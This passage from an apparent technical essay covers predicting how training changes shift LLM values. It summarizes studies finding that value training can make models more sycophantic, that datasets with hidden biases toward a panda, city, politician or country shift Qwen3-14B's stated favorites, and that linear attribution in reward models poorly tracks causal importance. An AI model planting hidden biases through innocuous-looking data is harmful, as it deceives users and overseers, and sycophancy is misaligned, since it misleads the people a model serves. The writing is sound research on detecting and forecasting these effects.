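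The good intentions behind a training change are an equally poor guide to its side effects. Arora, Schluter and colleagues report in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behavior* that training some values into a model can make it more sycophantic or addictive.

Predicting the size of a change is harder still. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's activations over a training dataset, then added a multiple of that average to the untrained model's activations as it answered test questions. The datasets contained hidden biases toward an animal, a politician or a place but appeared unrelated to them. The table shows the percentage of the time Qwen3-14B named each one as its favorite.

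| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |

The forecast had the right direction for three of the four, but its average error was 40.5 percentage points, not much better than the 46.0 from predicting no change. Wang and colleagues tried several multiples and reported the best result, so even this figure overstates the method's accuracy. The method was faster than training, however, taking about 450 seconds compared with 1,708 to 2,519 on the same processor.

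None of these experiments changed a reward weight, so their accuracy figures don't carry over directly. They trained models on fixed text, whereas reinforcement learning trains a model on its own responses, which change during the run. A new reward weight also leaves the initial responses the same and changes only how strongly training encourages each one.

To adapt the activation method to this setting, a developer could take the stored responses to a prompt, multiply each one's activations by its change in reward minus the prompt's average change, and average the results. Projecting this average onto a value's direction gives the covariance between the change in reward and the strength of that value in the activations. This is the covariance rule with an internal measurement in place of a label. It would let a developer screen hundreds of values without labeling every response for each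 one, but it first needs testing on real weight changes.

Basing the forecast on the model's own responses may avoid one source of error. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* describes a dataset in which the safer response in each pair was marked as preferred, yet training on it made the model less safe. Even the preferred responses were less safe than what the model already wrote. Reinforcement learning instead compares responses the model produced.

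### Inside a reward model

A developer might instead look inside a reward model for the parts that respond to flattery or honesty. The last step of a typical reward model is a linear function of its activations, so the developer can split the score exactly into contributions from the network's parts, a method called linear attribution. However, the parts with the largest contributions don't necessarily determine what the model rewards.

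*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this on two openly available 8-billion-parameter reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. It compared each part's contribution with its causal importance, measured by swapping that part's activations between a preferred and a rejected response and recording how much the score changed. If attribution were a good guide, the two rankings of the 64 parts would agree, but their average rank correlation was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM.

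On one pair of responses chosen for helpfulness, attribution ranked a part in Skywork's last layer highest, but the swaps had their largest effect in the first layer. Nadaf suggests that other parts can compensate for a change near the end of the network, while later layers can't repair a change near the start. The test used only one pair of responses each for helpfulness, correctness and safety, so the exact correlations could change a lot with more data. Still, none of the six comparisons showed a strong positive correlation, which is reason enough not to base a forecast on attribution alone.

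In another experiment in the same paper, an internal measurement conflicted with a direct test. Nadaf found a direction in Skywork's activations associated with agreement, and moving the activations along it raised the reward. But when he scored two pairs of responses written to test for sycophancy, Skywork strongly preferred the less sycophantic ones. Moving the activations along either the confidence direction or the hedging direction also raised the reward, even though confidence and hedging are near opposites, so these directions probably share something more general than the concepts they are named after. Two pairs are too few to settle how Skywork treats sycophancy. A developer could get a more direct answer, without access to the network's activations, by scoring a few hundred matched pairs under the old and new reward weights.
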